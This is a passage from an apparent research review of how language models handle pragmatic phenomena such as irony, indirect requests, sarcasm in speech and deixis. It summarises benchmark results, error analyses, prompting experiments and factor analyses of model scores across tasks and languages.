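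*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports scores by phenomenon. Native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and the researchers tested five models with between 8 billion and 111 billion parameters. Some items were multiple-choice questions with four answers. In others, the model read a remark and a second statement, and had to label the statement as following from the remark, contradicting it or neither. The table averages the published scores over the five models and four languages. Deixis means words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on the situation, and social pragmatics includes forms of address and polite refusals.

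| Phenomenon | Multiple choice | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Social pragmatics | 79% | 29% |
| Speech acts, such as requests and offers | 75% | 48% |
| Coherence | 71% | 61% |
| Implicature | 69% | 34% |
| Deixis | 62% | 43% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 33% |

Social pragmatics was the easiest phenomenon for models in the multiple-choice format and the hardest in the labelling format, where they did worse than random guessing. This reversal may have little to do with social understanding, because the two formats used different items and the labelling task contained a large share of contradictions, which the models often missed. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a ranking from one format as a ranking of skills.

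Scores for the same phenomenon also varied between languages. On multiple-choice questions about speech acts, the five models averaged 98 percent in Hindi and 51 percent in Tamil. Each language had only about ten questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the examples suggest a possible reason for the gap. A Tamil host who asks a departing guest "What is the rush?" is urging the guest to stay, but models took this as a question about an emergency. The high scores for indirect speech in PILAPS may therefore reflect how often the usual English hints appear in training data, more than a general ability to interpret hints. This explanation would fit the MIT team's name for the component that includes indirect requests, "social conventions".

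### Emphasis and sarcasm in speech

Written tests can't measure the intonation component that the MIT team found in people. Some newer models accept recordings as well as text, and researchers have begun to test whether these models can detect how something is said.

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tested how models interpret emphasis. For example, someone who stresses "book" in "I didn't take your book" suggests that they took something else. A professional actor recorded each sentence with the emphasis in different places, and the models had to choose between two possible meanings.

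| Listener or reader | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o's audio version | Recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Recording | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text, with the stressed words identified | 86.2% |

Most of the other speech models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o did much better when it was told in writing which words the speaker had stressed than its audio version did from the recording. It also scored 83.4 percent when a separate program identified the stressed words from the recording. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall therefore seems to come from difficulty hearing the emphasis, and much less from difficulty working out what it implies. The MIT team had ruled out the equivalent explanation in people.

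Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open-weight models on 92 tasks, about half of them from *MMSU* (2025), a broad test of spoken language. On tasks that a model can usually solve from the words alone, such as explaining puns and idioms, the open-weight models averaged 76.9 percent and Gemini scored 90.2 percent. On tasks about patterns within the recording, such as stress, intonation and pauses, the open-weight models averaged 33.5 percent and Gemini scored 75.4 percent.

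This gap is striking, but most of the sound tasks test only whether a model can identify what is audible, such as which word the speaker stressed, and not whether it can work out what the speaker meant by it. Peng and colleagues put tasks that require both steps in a separate group and left them out of these averages. The results therefore show that many models lack the perceptual ability they would need to interpret intonation, but not how well they would interpret it if they had that ability.

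The missing information is often present inside the model. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma-4 12B, and it correctly identified which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch 97.9 percent of the time. The model itself answered the same questions correctly 49.4 percent of the time, which is about chance. The classifier had the advantage of being trained for this task and given the start and end of each stretch. Even so, the model's internal activity evidently contained information about pitch that its answers didn't reflect.

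The researchers then trained two models to use such cues, while penalising them for changing their answers to questions about content. Accuracy on the sound-pattern tasks rose by 31 points in one model and 44 in the other, while average accuracy on the word-based tasks changed by less than one point. Without the penalty, accuracy on the word-based tasks fell by 10.5 points in one model and 5.6 in the other. Because the researchers designed the training to keep the word-based scores steady, that steadiness is only weak evidence that the two kinds of task require separate skills.

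Better hearing also didn't reliably improve the models' understanding of sarcasm. On seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, with questions unlike those used in training, average accuracy fell by 4.1 points in one model and rose by 4.3 in the other.

In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, with or without the recording, and asked whether the speaker was being sarcastic. In 7.5 percent of cases with the English clips, adding the recording enabled Qwen3-Omni to detect sarcasm it had missed, but in another 9.8 percent it led the model to report sarcasm that wasn't there. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) also found that sound helps models detect sarcasm they would otherwise miss but causes false alarms.

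The false alarms seem to come from a stereotype of expressive speech. In the English clips, sarcastic remarks tended to be louder, longer and lower in pitch than sincere ones, but the remarks that models wrongly judged sarcastic tended to be higher in pitch, with more pauses. Chen and colleagues tested this by raising the pitch by 8.8 percent and lengthening the pauses in sincere English clips that the two Qwen models had judged correctly. The models then judged 34 to 61 percent of them sarcastic, depending on the model and the version of the recording. When the researchers tried the same change on Gemini 3 Flash Preview with clips in both languages, it changed its answer on 5 to 17 percent of them.

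These models do use the speaker's voice when judging sarcasm, but they rely on the wrong features of it. A person with this problem might understand written irony well and still misjudge spoken irony, which would be consistent with a separate skill for intonation. To test that idea properly, researchers would need to compare many speech models on several tasks that require inference from intonation, but few such tasks exist. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), a study of how software encodes the melody of speech, calls for the standard tests of speech models to include implicatures and speech acts that depend on intonation.

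### What the accuracy profile shows

Irony and indirect requests fell into the same component in the MIT study, but in English, the eight models in PILAPS averaged 21 points lower on irony than on indirect speech. A difference in difficulty is enough to explain this gap.

Suppose one ability underlies both phenomena, and the irony questions are harder by the amount the two averages imply. Gemini got 97 percent on indirect speech, so by the item response theory formula given earlier, it should get roughly 90 percent on irony. It actually got 97 percent. The difference is about two of the 25 irony questions, which is too small to suggest a separate skill.

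A crossover, in which each of two models outperforms the other on a different phenomenon, would be harder to explain by difficulty alone. The best candidate among the English constructed items involves two of the smallest models.

| Phenomenon | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| Deceit | 78.3% | 71.7% |
| Flouted maxims | 63.3% | 51.7% |
| Irony | 50.7% | 49.3% |
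| Metaphor | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Humour | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Coherence | 52.5% | 79.2% |

Llama is ahead on indirect speech and irony, which belong to the same component in people, while Qwen has its largest lead on coherence, which belongs to another. Separate skills would produce this kind of pattern. But Llama's leads are small, at most two or three questions on any one phenomenon. Eight models also form 28 pairs, so at least one pair could easily show such a pattern by chance. Llama's coherence score is close to the 50 percent that guessing would give, and might reflect trouble with that task's format. In Chinese, Qwen is ahead on all seven phenomena.

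The strongest models provide even less evidence. Gemini missed an average of about five of the 165 constructed questions in English, more than three of them on coherence, and that is too few errors to show whether its abilities are separate. It scored lower on the television questions, where its English scores followed the same order as native speakers' scores, with humour lowest and irony highest.

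## How errors change when the context or the prompt changes

Irony scores may be lower than metaphor scores only because the irony questions are harder. Researchers can partly control for difficulty by changing the input and checking which phenomena the change affects. They can also examine which wrong answers models choose, because two phenomena can be equally hard for different reasons.

### Deleting and scrambling the story

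Hu and colleagues removed the stories from the test items on five phenomena, leaving only the remark, the question and the possible answers. In one shortened item, the reader learns only that Dan said "The dog knocked it over" and has to choose why he said it. In the full version, Dan himself has broken his mother's vase. The researchers gave the shortened items to 30 people and to the three models that had done best on the full versions.

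Without the story, accuracy fell most for irony, then for white lies and flouted maxims, and less for indirect speech and metaphor, in both people and models. The father's remark "it is so pleasant here" could be sincere or ironic, and a listener can tell which only by knowing that the children are fighting. "I am getting cold" is such a common hint that a listener can usually guess its purpose without the story. The squirrel metaphor depends mainly on knowing what squirrels do, and its story added only that two men were discussing an investment company.

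Irony and indirect requests therefore seem to need different information, although they belong to the same component in the MIT study. This doesn't make them different skills, because deleting a story removes evidence that even a perfect reader would need. The people in this experiment presumably didn't lose any ability when they read the items without the stories.

Hu and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each story, or all of its words, without changing the question or the answers. The models still did reasonably well on most phenomena, but not on metaphor, possibly because a metaphor depends on which noun describes which, and shuffling the words removes that information. In the vase question, the correct answer itself mentions that Dan broke the vase, so a model could work out the story from the answers and the shuffled words. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled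 versions, and the models date from 2022, so the result may not hold for people or current models.

Current models still depend on context. When Hong and colleagues gave eight models only a Chinese online comment, the question and the five answers, average accuracy fell from 68.7 to 29.6 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing. With three of the models, they also removed one layer of context at a time. Accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points without the original post, by 4 to 5 without the surrounding exchange and by about 1 without the comment being answered. These losses add up to only about 12 points, so the layers probably contain overlapping clues. But a large overall drop was almost guaranteed, because annotators had discarded questions that a reader could answer without context.

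### The same question in different situations

Deleting a story can leave a test question without a clear answer. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) avoids this by keeping the wording of a remark fixed and changing the situation around it. All the remarks are questions. "Have you done your homework?" is a reprimand when a father says it to a daughter who is playing a game, but when a panicked student says it to her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done hers.

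Each item has five possible interpretations, and the wrong ones would fit the same words in other situations, so a model can't choose correctly from the wording alone. GPT-4o wrote the situations and interpretations, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five human annotators chose the same answer.

On a harder set of 400 items, OpenAI's o3 did best of twelve models, with 67 percent. Ten of the others scored between 56 and 65 percent, while people averaged 88 percent. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the items. They favoured items on which models had agreed less with people, or on which people had rejected the answer GPT-4o intended. The agreement rule had already removed items that people found confusing. On the full set, GPT-4o got 82 percent.

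The models often read too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People chose the plain request, but models chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

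### Literal and other errors

On PragMega questions, models err mainly by taking remarks too literally. In the first comparison by Hu and colleagues, people occasionally chose the literal answer and rarely chose any other wrong one. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 showed a similar pattern but chose the literal answer more often. Its other errors also followed a pattern. When it missed a punchline, it was much more likely to choose a slapstick ending, such as whipped cream in a customer's face, than one that wasn't funny at all.

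Cao and colleagues counted how often their eight models made each type of error. The table gives the results for the English constructed items, next to the share of literal errors expected if a model chose among the wrong answers at random.

| Phenomenon | Literal share of errors | Share if wrong answers were random | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 95% | 33% | 64 |
| Irony | 94% | 33% | 206 |
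| Metaphor | 88% | 50% | 117 |
| Deceit | 76% | 33% | 80 |
| Flouted maxims | 72% | 33% | 152 |
| Humour | 48% | 25% | 186 |

Irony was much harder than indirect speech, but almost all the errors on both were literal. Humour was about as hard as irony, yet fewer than half of the errors on it were literal. Difficulty alone can't explain this difference, but the question format might. A humour question has no remark to take literally, and its "literal" answer is a sensible ending that isn't funny.

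The figures also suggest that the four smallest models, which scored about 50 percent on irony, were mostly guessing between the ironic and the literal answer. They made 146 of the 206 irony errors, and in at least 133 of those 146 they chose the literal answer.

On television dialogue, models made a larger share of literal errors than native speakers did.

| Phenomenon | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
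|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Flouted maxims | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

The direction is the same in all six comparisons, but with ten people per language, there were few errors to classify. The English gaps for irony and maxims could easily be due to chance, and the 15 percent for Chinese irony is three errors out of 20. When people misunderstood a flouted maxim in Chinese, they usually realised that the speaker was hinting at something but chose the wrong meaning.

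### Prompts about reasoning and about the speaker

Cao and colleagues then compared a plain prompt with one that had the model reason step by step before answering and one that had it describe what the speaker was thinking or intending. The table shows the results for the six phenomena whose errors were classified, again on the English constructed items.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Literal share of errors |
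|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| Step by step | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| Speaker's mental state | 76.2% | 73.1% |

The shifts in the literal share were small but went in the same directions on the Chinese constructed items and on television dialogue in both languages. Accuracy changed less consistently. The mental-state prompt raised it in every case, but step-by-step reasoning lowered it on the Chinese constructed items and the English television dialogue. Part of the mental-state prompt's effect may come from its wording, since the version that gave the highest accuracy, out of three, asked what the speaker meant beyond the literal meaning.

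Cao and colleagues conclude that avoiding the literal reading is distinct from finding the intended one. If so, pragmatic inference would divide by stage instead of by phenomenon. This resembles Grice's account, in which irony and metaphor share a first step but differ in later ones. A model could be good at the first stage for every phenomenon and still be poor at the second for some.

The prompting results support this conclusion less than they seem to. When a prompt turns literal errors into correct answers, other errors become a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their number stays the same. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, the mental-state prompt reduced literal errors from about 21 to 17 per 100 answers, while other errors stayed at about 6. When the prompt steered models away from a literal reading, they seem to have mostly chosen the correct answer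 instead.

The errors in *DRInQ* are better evidence for a division by stage. In PragMega the literal answer is always wrong, so a model can score better by avoiding it, whether or not it understands the speaker. In *DRInQ* a plain reading is sometimes correct, and models lose points by looking for a hidden meaning. So a model's tendency to depart from the literal meaning seems partly separate from its ability to identify the intended one.

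Step-by-step reasoning helped most with the indirect replies that mean yes or no. It raised accuracy on these by 5.7 points in English, compared with about 1 point on the constructed items, although the models started at similar levels on both. Reasoning may have the opposite effect on another kind of implicature. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models interpret "some" and "or" literally. If the same models showed both effects, that would suggest that one-off hints and "some, not all" inferences depend on partly different processes, as Levinson's distinction between particularized and generalized inferences would allow. But the yes-or-no questions also have only two answers and no story, so reasoning may help with them because of their format.

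More specific instructions can help weaker models considerably. Arai and Ren prompted models to first work out what a question would mean without context and then consider how the situation changed it. They also tried warning models against assuming hostility or relying on irrelevant details. With the best of these prompts, accuracy on the full set rose from 41 to 73 percent for GPT-5 nano and from 71 to 81 percent for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for larger models. GPT-5 nano evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it under the standard prompt.

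### Prompts that explain a theory of pragmatics

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of Grice's account or of relevance theory into the prompt and had models reason according to that theory. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, on five PragMega phenomena. The Grice prompt improved every model's overall accuracy, by up to 9.6 points. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six models.

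| Phenomenon | Plain | Step by step | Grice | Relevance theory | Change in number of errors, Grice against plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 58.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 71.0% | −41% |
| Indirect speech | 81.5% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 87.2% | −37% |
| Metaphor | 71.8% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 77.0% | −22% |
| Flouted maxims | 60.3% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 59.7% | −13% |
| Deceit | 85.3% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 83.7% | +16% |

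Irony improved most, and it did so in all six models. GPT-4o went from 69 to 92 percent, although step-by-step reasoning without any theory had already raised its score to 86. The results for maxims were inconsistent. The Grice prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 76 to 89 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 52 to 49. On deceit, GPT-4o stayed at 97 percent, two models improved, and three got worse, including Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 77 to 66.

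Only part of the improvement came from the content of the theories. Sato and colleagues also had models reason according to an invented theory, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatics", without explaining it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 84 to 90 percent, the same as when the prompt mentioned Grice's theory without summarizing it. The full Grice summary raised accuracy to 94 percent, so the explanation also helped. The word "pragmatics" may have been enough to make the model consider meanings beyond the speaker's literal words.

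### Whether selective gains show separate skills

Irony scores rose 17 points and scores on flouted maxims rose 5, although the models started at almost the same level on both, so room to improve doesn't explain the difference. In other comparisons, a prompt that helps equally with everything can seem to target irony because low scores have more room to improve. GPT-4o, for example, could hardly have improved on deceit.

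The answer options might explain why the Grice prompt affects some types of question differently from others. Suppose the prompt mainly discourages literal answers. In irony and indirect-speech questions, the other wrong answers are irrelevant or only loosely related to the story, so a model that rejects the literal answer will usually find the right one. Questions on metaphor, maxims and deceit also include wrong answers that attribute a different hidden meaning or motive to the speaker. In the latte example, one wrong answer is that Jane is hinting that a coffee break is not a good time to discuss men, so a model that rejects the literal answer still has to choose between two possible hints.

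The results fit this explanation well. The prompt removed 41 percent of errors on irony and 37 percent on indirect speech, and no more than 22 percent on any of the other three. But irony and indirect speech belong to the same component in people, so a shared skill could also produce this pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving every question one literal answer and the same number of plausible but wrong hidden meanings.

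When the prompt mentioned Grice's theory without summarizing it, irony scores rose by an average of 9 points and deceit scores fell by an average of 9. Irony scores rose in five of the six models, and deceit scores fell in all six. A single ability can't easily produce such opposite changes, which are also harder to explain by room to improve or a general aversion to literal answers.

The effect may still be partly due to chance, because the test apparently has only about 20 different deceit questions and 25 irony questions, each in five versions with the answers reordered. A 9-point change on deceit is therefore about two questions. The effect may also result from an assumption that the prompt introduces. In Grice's account, listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which helps them understand an ironic friend but misleads them when a boy lies about his homework. A person who trusted every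 speaker would make the same mistake even if they had the skill to detect lies. Researchers could test this explanation by stating in the prompt that speakers sometimes deceive, then checking whether the deceit scores recover while the irony scores stay high.

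## Whether pragmatic scores rise and fall together across models

The MIT team counted pragmatic skills in people by checking which test scores rose and fell together. Researchers can do the same with language models by treating each model as one test-taker. Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of a full set of pragmatic tests across many models, so the evidence is less direct. It comes from factor analyses of standard benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, coding and so on, a study of pragmatics and theory of mind in 48 models, and correlations that anyone can calculate from the PILAPS scores.

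### The general factor in ordinary benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. That factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In people, the leading component of scores on a set of mental tests usually accounts for only 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

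Irony and metaphor scores will therefore probably correlate across models even if the two skills have nothing special in common.

A strong general factor also doesn't necessarily extend to tests that weren't used to derive it. The same paper tested up to ten models on visual puzzles in which the model has to complete a pattern. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though the sample is tiny.

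### Studies that find several factors

Other researchers have found more than one factor. Kearns describes the first such study, which a team led by the cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell published in 2023. It covered 29 language models and found three factors, which the team called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so they were related but far from identical. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which the team expected with so few language models.

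Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. One of them, "social and ethical judgment", sounds close to pragmatics. But two choices in the analysis made it more likely to find many separate skills. The researchers chose the number of factors partly by a rule of thumb that tends to keep too many in small samples. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, so the analysis could not find a general ability above them.

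Their results show that task labels can be poor predictors of which tasks go together. Two question-answering tests, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, loaded mainly on different factors. A summarising test and a mathematics test loaded mainly on the same factor, apparently because both reward exactness. Irony and metaphor questions might also group by what they require of a model rather than by their names.

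The number of factors still depends on the method when samples are larger. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used three factors to analyse 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions. Three factors gave stable and interpretable results when the researchers split the data at random. One of them mainly reflected a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

A general factor and narrower ones can also coexist. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The researchers preferred one with a general factor plus a narrower factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

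Hardy and colleagues also reassigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The more flexible structures could still fit well, even though the groups of questions were now meaningless. A future study that sorted questions into irony, metaphor and so on would need the same check, because a good fit wouldn't by itself show that those labels correspond to skills.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. The leading component accounted for 92 percent of the variation on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise. However, each figure comes from only seven models, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor in either period.

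Krakauer also removed the leading component from the scores of 19 models and found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain in one ability and lose in another. But removing the component would produce about the same average even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the leading component, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

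### How size and training can produce a general factor

Krakauer distinguishes a mechanistic general factor, which reflects a process that all the tasks use, from a statistical one, which arises for other reasons. The most obvious is model size. Suppose, with invented figures, that irony and metaphor depend on separate mechanisms but both improve as models get larger. Differences in size produce a standard deviation of 14 points in the scores on each task, and independent influences specific to each task produce one of 10 points. The two scores will then correlate at 0.66 across all the models, but at zero among models of the same size.

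*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) tested how well models at different stages of training understand what speakers intend. It found that even models trained only to predict text had some pragmatic competence, which increased with model size and the amount of training data. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor in ordinary benchmarks also rose strongly and consistently with model size, while most of the narrower factors hardly rose.

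Model size explains only part of the correlation between scores. Kearns analysed 19 sets of reasoning questions from a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. Models of the same size can differ in training data quality, training length and release date, and any of these could improve many skills at once. Krakauer removed the trend of improvement over time and found that the leading component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, which is still large.

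The results also depend on the scale researchers use to measure performance. In Kearns's first analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the 19 sets of questions shared. After he transformed the percentages to allow for scores levelling off near the bottom and top of the range, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent. Including model size in the analysis barely changed the shares. Some of the apparent generality therefore came from treating every percentage point as an equal step in ability.

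A general factor can also arise from many small abilities, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed as an alternative to a single general intelligence. If each test draws on a random 50 of 100 unrelated pieces of knowledge, any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no single ability contributes to all the tests. For example, knowing what people find embarrassing could help a model with both irony and white lies, and knowing what squirrels do could help with both a metaphor and a joke.

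Training can also make scores diverge. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models trained to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following test but tended to do worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though the second effect was much less consistent. Heavy training on polite conversation might similarly make scores on white lies diverge from scores on metaphor, for reasons that have little to do with how a model understands either.

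### Pragmatics and theory of mind in 48 models

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether models that are good at pragmatics are also good at theory of mind. They gave 48 open models from seven families 16 sets of pragmatic questions, covering ten phenomena, and 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. All the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answer was the option whose words it gave the highest average probability.

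The average scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.81 if the 48 models were independent, but models from the same family are not, so the real uncertainty is greater. In the extreme case where each family counted as a single observation, the interval would run from −0.15 to 0.95.

Model size alone also produced a correlation of about 0.68 in the invented example. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tested whether theory-of-mind scores predict pragmatic scores better than general language ability does. They measured language ability with BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and SNLI, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. After controlling for model size and whether a model had further training after pretraining, they found that theory-of-mind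 scores were clearly the better predictor.

This is some evidence that pragmatics and theory of mind share more than general language competence, but other explanations are possible. The researchers sorted the models into only three size groups, and the smallest group included every model up to 8 billion parameters. Theory-of-mind scores may have predicted pragmatic scores partly because the larger models in that group did better on both. The comparison also didn't include a test of mathematics or general knowledge, which might have predicted pragmatic scores just as well.

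The theory-of-mind and pragmatic tests may also overlap in content. The researchers used a classification that counts understanding non-literal communication as one of seven aspects of theory of mind. If some theory-of-mind questions were about irony or white lies, a correlation with pragmatic scores would be unsurprising.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that, once the analysis included enough information about a model, its expected score would not depend on whether a test was of pragmatics or theory of mind. They found no difference, with an estimate of −0.03 on a log-odds scale. But the 95 percent interval ran from −0.74 to 0.67, so the data are also compatible with a large difference. For a model that scores 60 percent on one kind of test, the interval allows an expected score of anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent on the other.

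This analysis compares average difficulty, so even a precise result would have provided little evidence about shared skills. A more informative analysis would check whether some models are relatively better at pragmatics and others at theory of mind. The researchers tried a version that allowed for more of these differences, but the calculation did not reach a stable answer.

The correlation of 0.68 also comes from averages over all the pragmatic tests, so it can't show whether scores on irony, metaphor and indirect speech rise and fall together. The scores on the 16 separate question sets would be a good starting point for a factor analysis, although 48 related models would be a small sample.

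### Correlations between phenomena in eight models

PILAPS has fewer models but gives a separate score for each phenomenon. Cao and colleagues do not report how these scores correlate, so the correlations and intervals below are new calculations from their published accuracies, starting with the English constructed items.

| Phenomenon compared with irony | Correlation across eight models | 95% confidence interval |
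|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Flouted maxims | 0.92 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Deceit | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.98 |
| Metaphor | 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.97 |
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.95 |
| Indirect speech | 0.59 | −0.19 to 0.92 |

Across models, scores on the seven phenomena correlate positively in all 21 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.75. The leading component accounts for 79 percent of the variation in scores, much like the general factor in ordinary benchmarks.

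Across models, irony scores correlate least with scores on indirect speech, although the two skills belong to the same component in people. Irony scores correlate more strongly with scores on coherence, which belongs to a different component in people. Taken at face value, this would mean that pragmatic skills divide differently in models than in people.

Eight models are far too few to support that conclusion. The interval for the correlation between irony and indirect speech includes both zero and very high values. In a direct test of the difference between the two correlations, 0.92 and 0.59, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time. Leaving out Gemini, the strongest model, changes the two correlations to 0.88 and 0.38. The sample also includes three Llama models and three Qwen models, so it effectively has fewer than eight independent data points.

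The indirect-speech scores also vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. They range from 75 to 97 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 27 for the humour scores. On a test of 20 equally hard questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points.

Results on the Chinese versions of the same questions support this explanation. The models' indirect-speech scores range from 37 to 100 percent in Chinese. Irony correlates with indirect speech at 0.79 and with humour at 0.87, a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.32 in English. A real division between irony and indirect speech should have appeared in both languages, unless it depends on the language.

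The high correlation between irony and humour is not strong evidence for a shared skill either, because it mostly reflects the difference between large and small models. The four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 23 and 57 percent on the English humour questions, but all scored close to 50 percent on irony, where they seem to have been mostly guessing. The irony questions may have been too hard to show which of these models understood irony better.

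PILAPS tests irony, humour and maxims with both constructed items and television dialogue, so it can also be used to check whether the three are separate skills. If irony were a separate skill, a model's score on constructed irony should predict its score on television irony better than it predicts its score on television humour. The table shows the correlations in English.

| Constructed items | Television irony | Television humour | Television maxims |
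|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Humour | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Flouted maxims | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

On average, scores on the same phenomenon correlate at 0.90 and scores on different phenomena at 0.87. A model's humour score therefore predicts its performance on irony in new material about as well as its irony score does. This suggests that these tests mostly measure something common to all three phenomena. The common part may not be pragmatic, since a mathematics score might have predicted television irony too. There may also be small separate skills that would be unlikely to show up with only eight models.

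Testing 48 independent models would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.59 to between 0.37 and 0.75, enough to distinguish it from 0.92. Researchers would also need harder questions about indirect speech and easier ones about irony, so that scores could vary among both strong and weak models.

### Judging and producing pragmatic language

Pragmatic ability in models may divide more clearly by task than by phenomenon. Besides questions with false assumptions, Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models on the choice between words such as "a" and "the" in German. People say "the sun" because there is only one, and "a sun" would wrongly suggest there might be others. The models acted as speakers by filling a gap in a short story with one of two words, and as listeners by judging whether a completed sentence was appropriate.

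Qwen-3-14B chose the right word less than half the time but judged almost every sentence correctly, a difference of 56 percentage points. GPT-5 always chose the right word but was 14 points less accurate at judging sentences. Each model outperformed the other on one of the two tasks, and both gaps are too large to come from only one or two questions.

This crossover could reflect a tolerant standard for judging sentences rather than two separate skills. A sentence with "a" where "the" would be better is odd but grammatical, so a model might call it appropriate while never choosing to write it. The researchers used only one wording of the judging prompt, so they can't say whether a stricter instruction would have brought GPT-5's two scores closer together.

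Sieker and Zarrieß also compared the two tasks item by item. GPT-4o chose the right word in 64 percent of the items it had judged correctly, and in all of those it had judged incorrectly. Most of the other models also chose the right word less often in items they had judged correctly than in items they had judged incorrectly. A preference for particular words could explain part of this pattern. The models produced "a" correctly much more often than "the", so a model that readily writes "a" but tends to reject it when judging would choose the right word in the same items it misjudges.

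The relation reversed for several models on logic problems, where they either completed a conclusion or judged whether one followed. GPT-4o completed 92 percent of conclusions correctly when it had judged the same item correctly, and 14 percent when it had not. For this model, judging and producing seem closely linked in logic but not in word choice. Some of the other logic results are unreliable because models ignored the required answer format. For example, only 5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments were usable.

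The 48-model study and PILAPS both used multiple-choice questions, so any common factor in their scores might not extend to what models write. A factor analysis could test this by including several multiple-choice tasks and several writing tasks for each phenomenon. For irony, the writing tasks could include explaining an ironic remark and making one.

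## Training and ablation experiments

Correlations across models may arise only because larger models are better at everything, so researchers have also changed a single model by training it on one phenomenon or switching off some of its units. Few of these experiments study pragmatic inference, and none directly compares irony with metaphor.

### Training a model on indirect answers

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no. For example, if someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and hears "Can birds fly?", the reply means yes. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies in just over half of the roughly 45,500 training exchanges.

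The researchers compared two versions of this training. In one, each exchange came with only the correct answer. In the other, it also came with a one-line explanation, and the model learned to write an explanation before answering. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. Training with explanations raised the average F1 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, from 69.6 to 93.3 on new exchanges. Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, scored 93.1 without the training.

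The researchers then gave Gemma six other tests. One covers presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, and the reference test is about deixis, the use of words such as "here".

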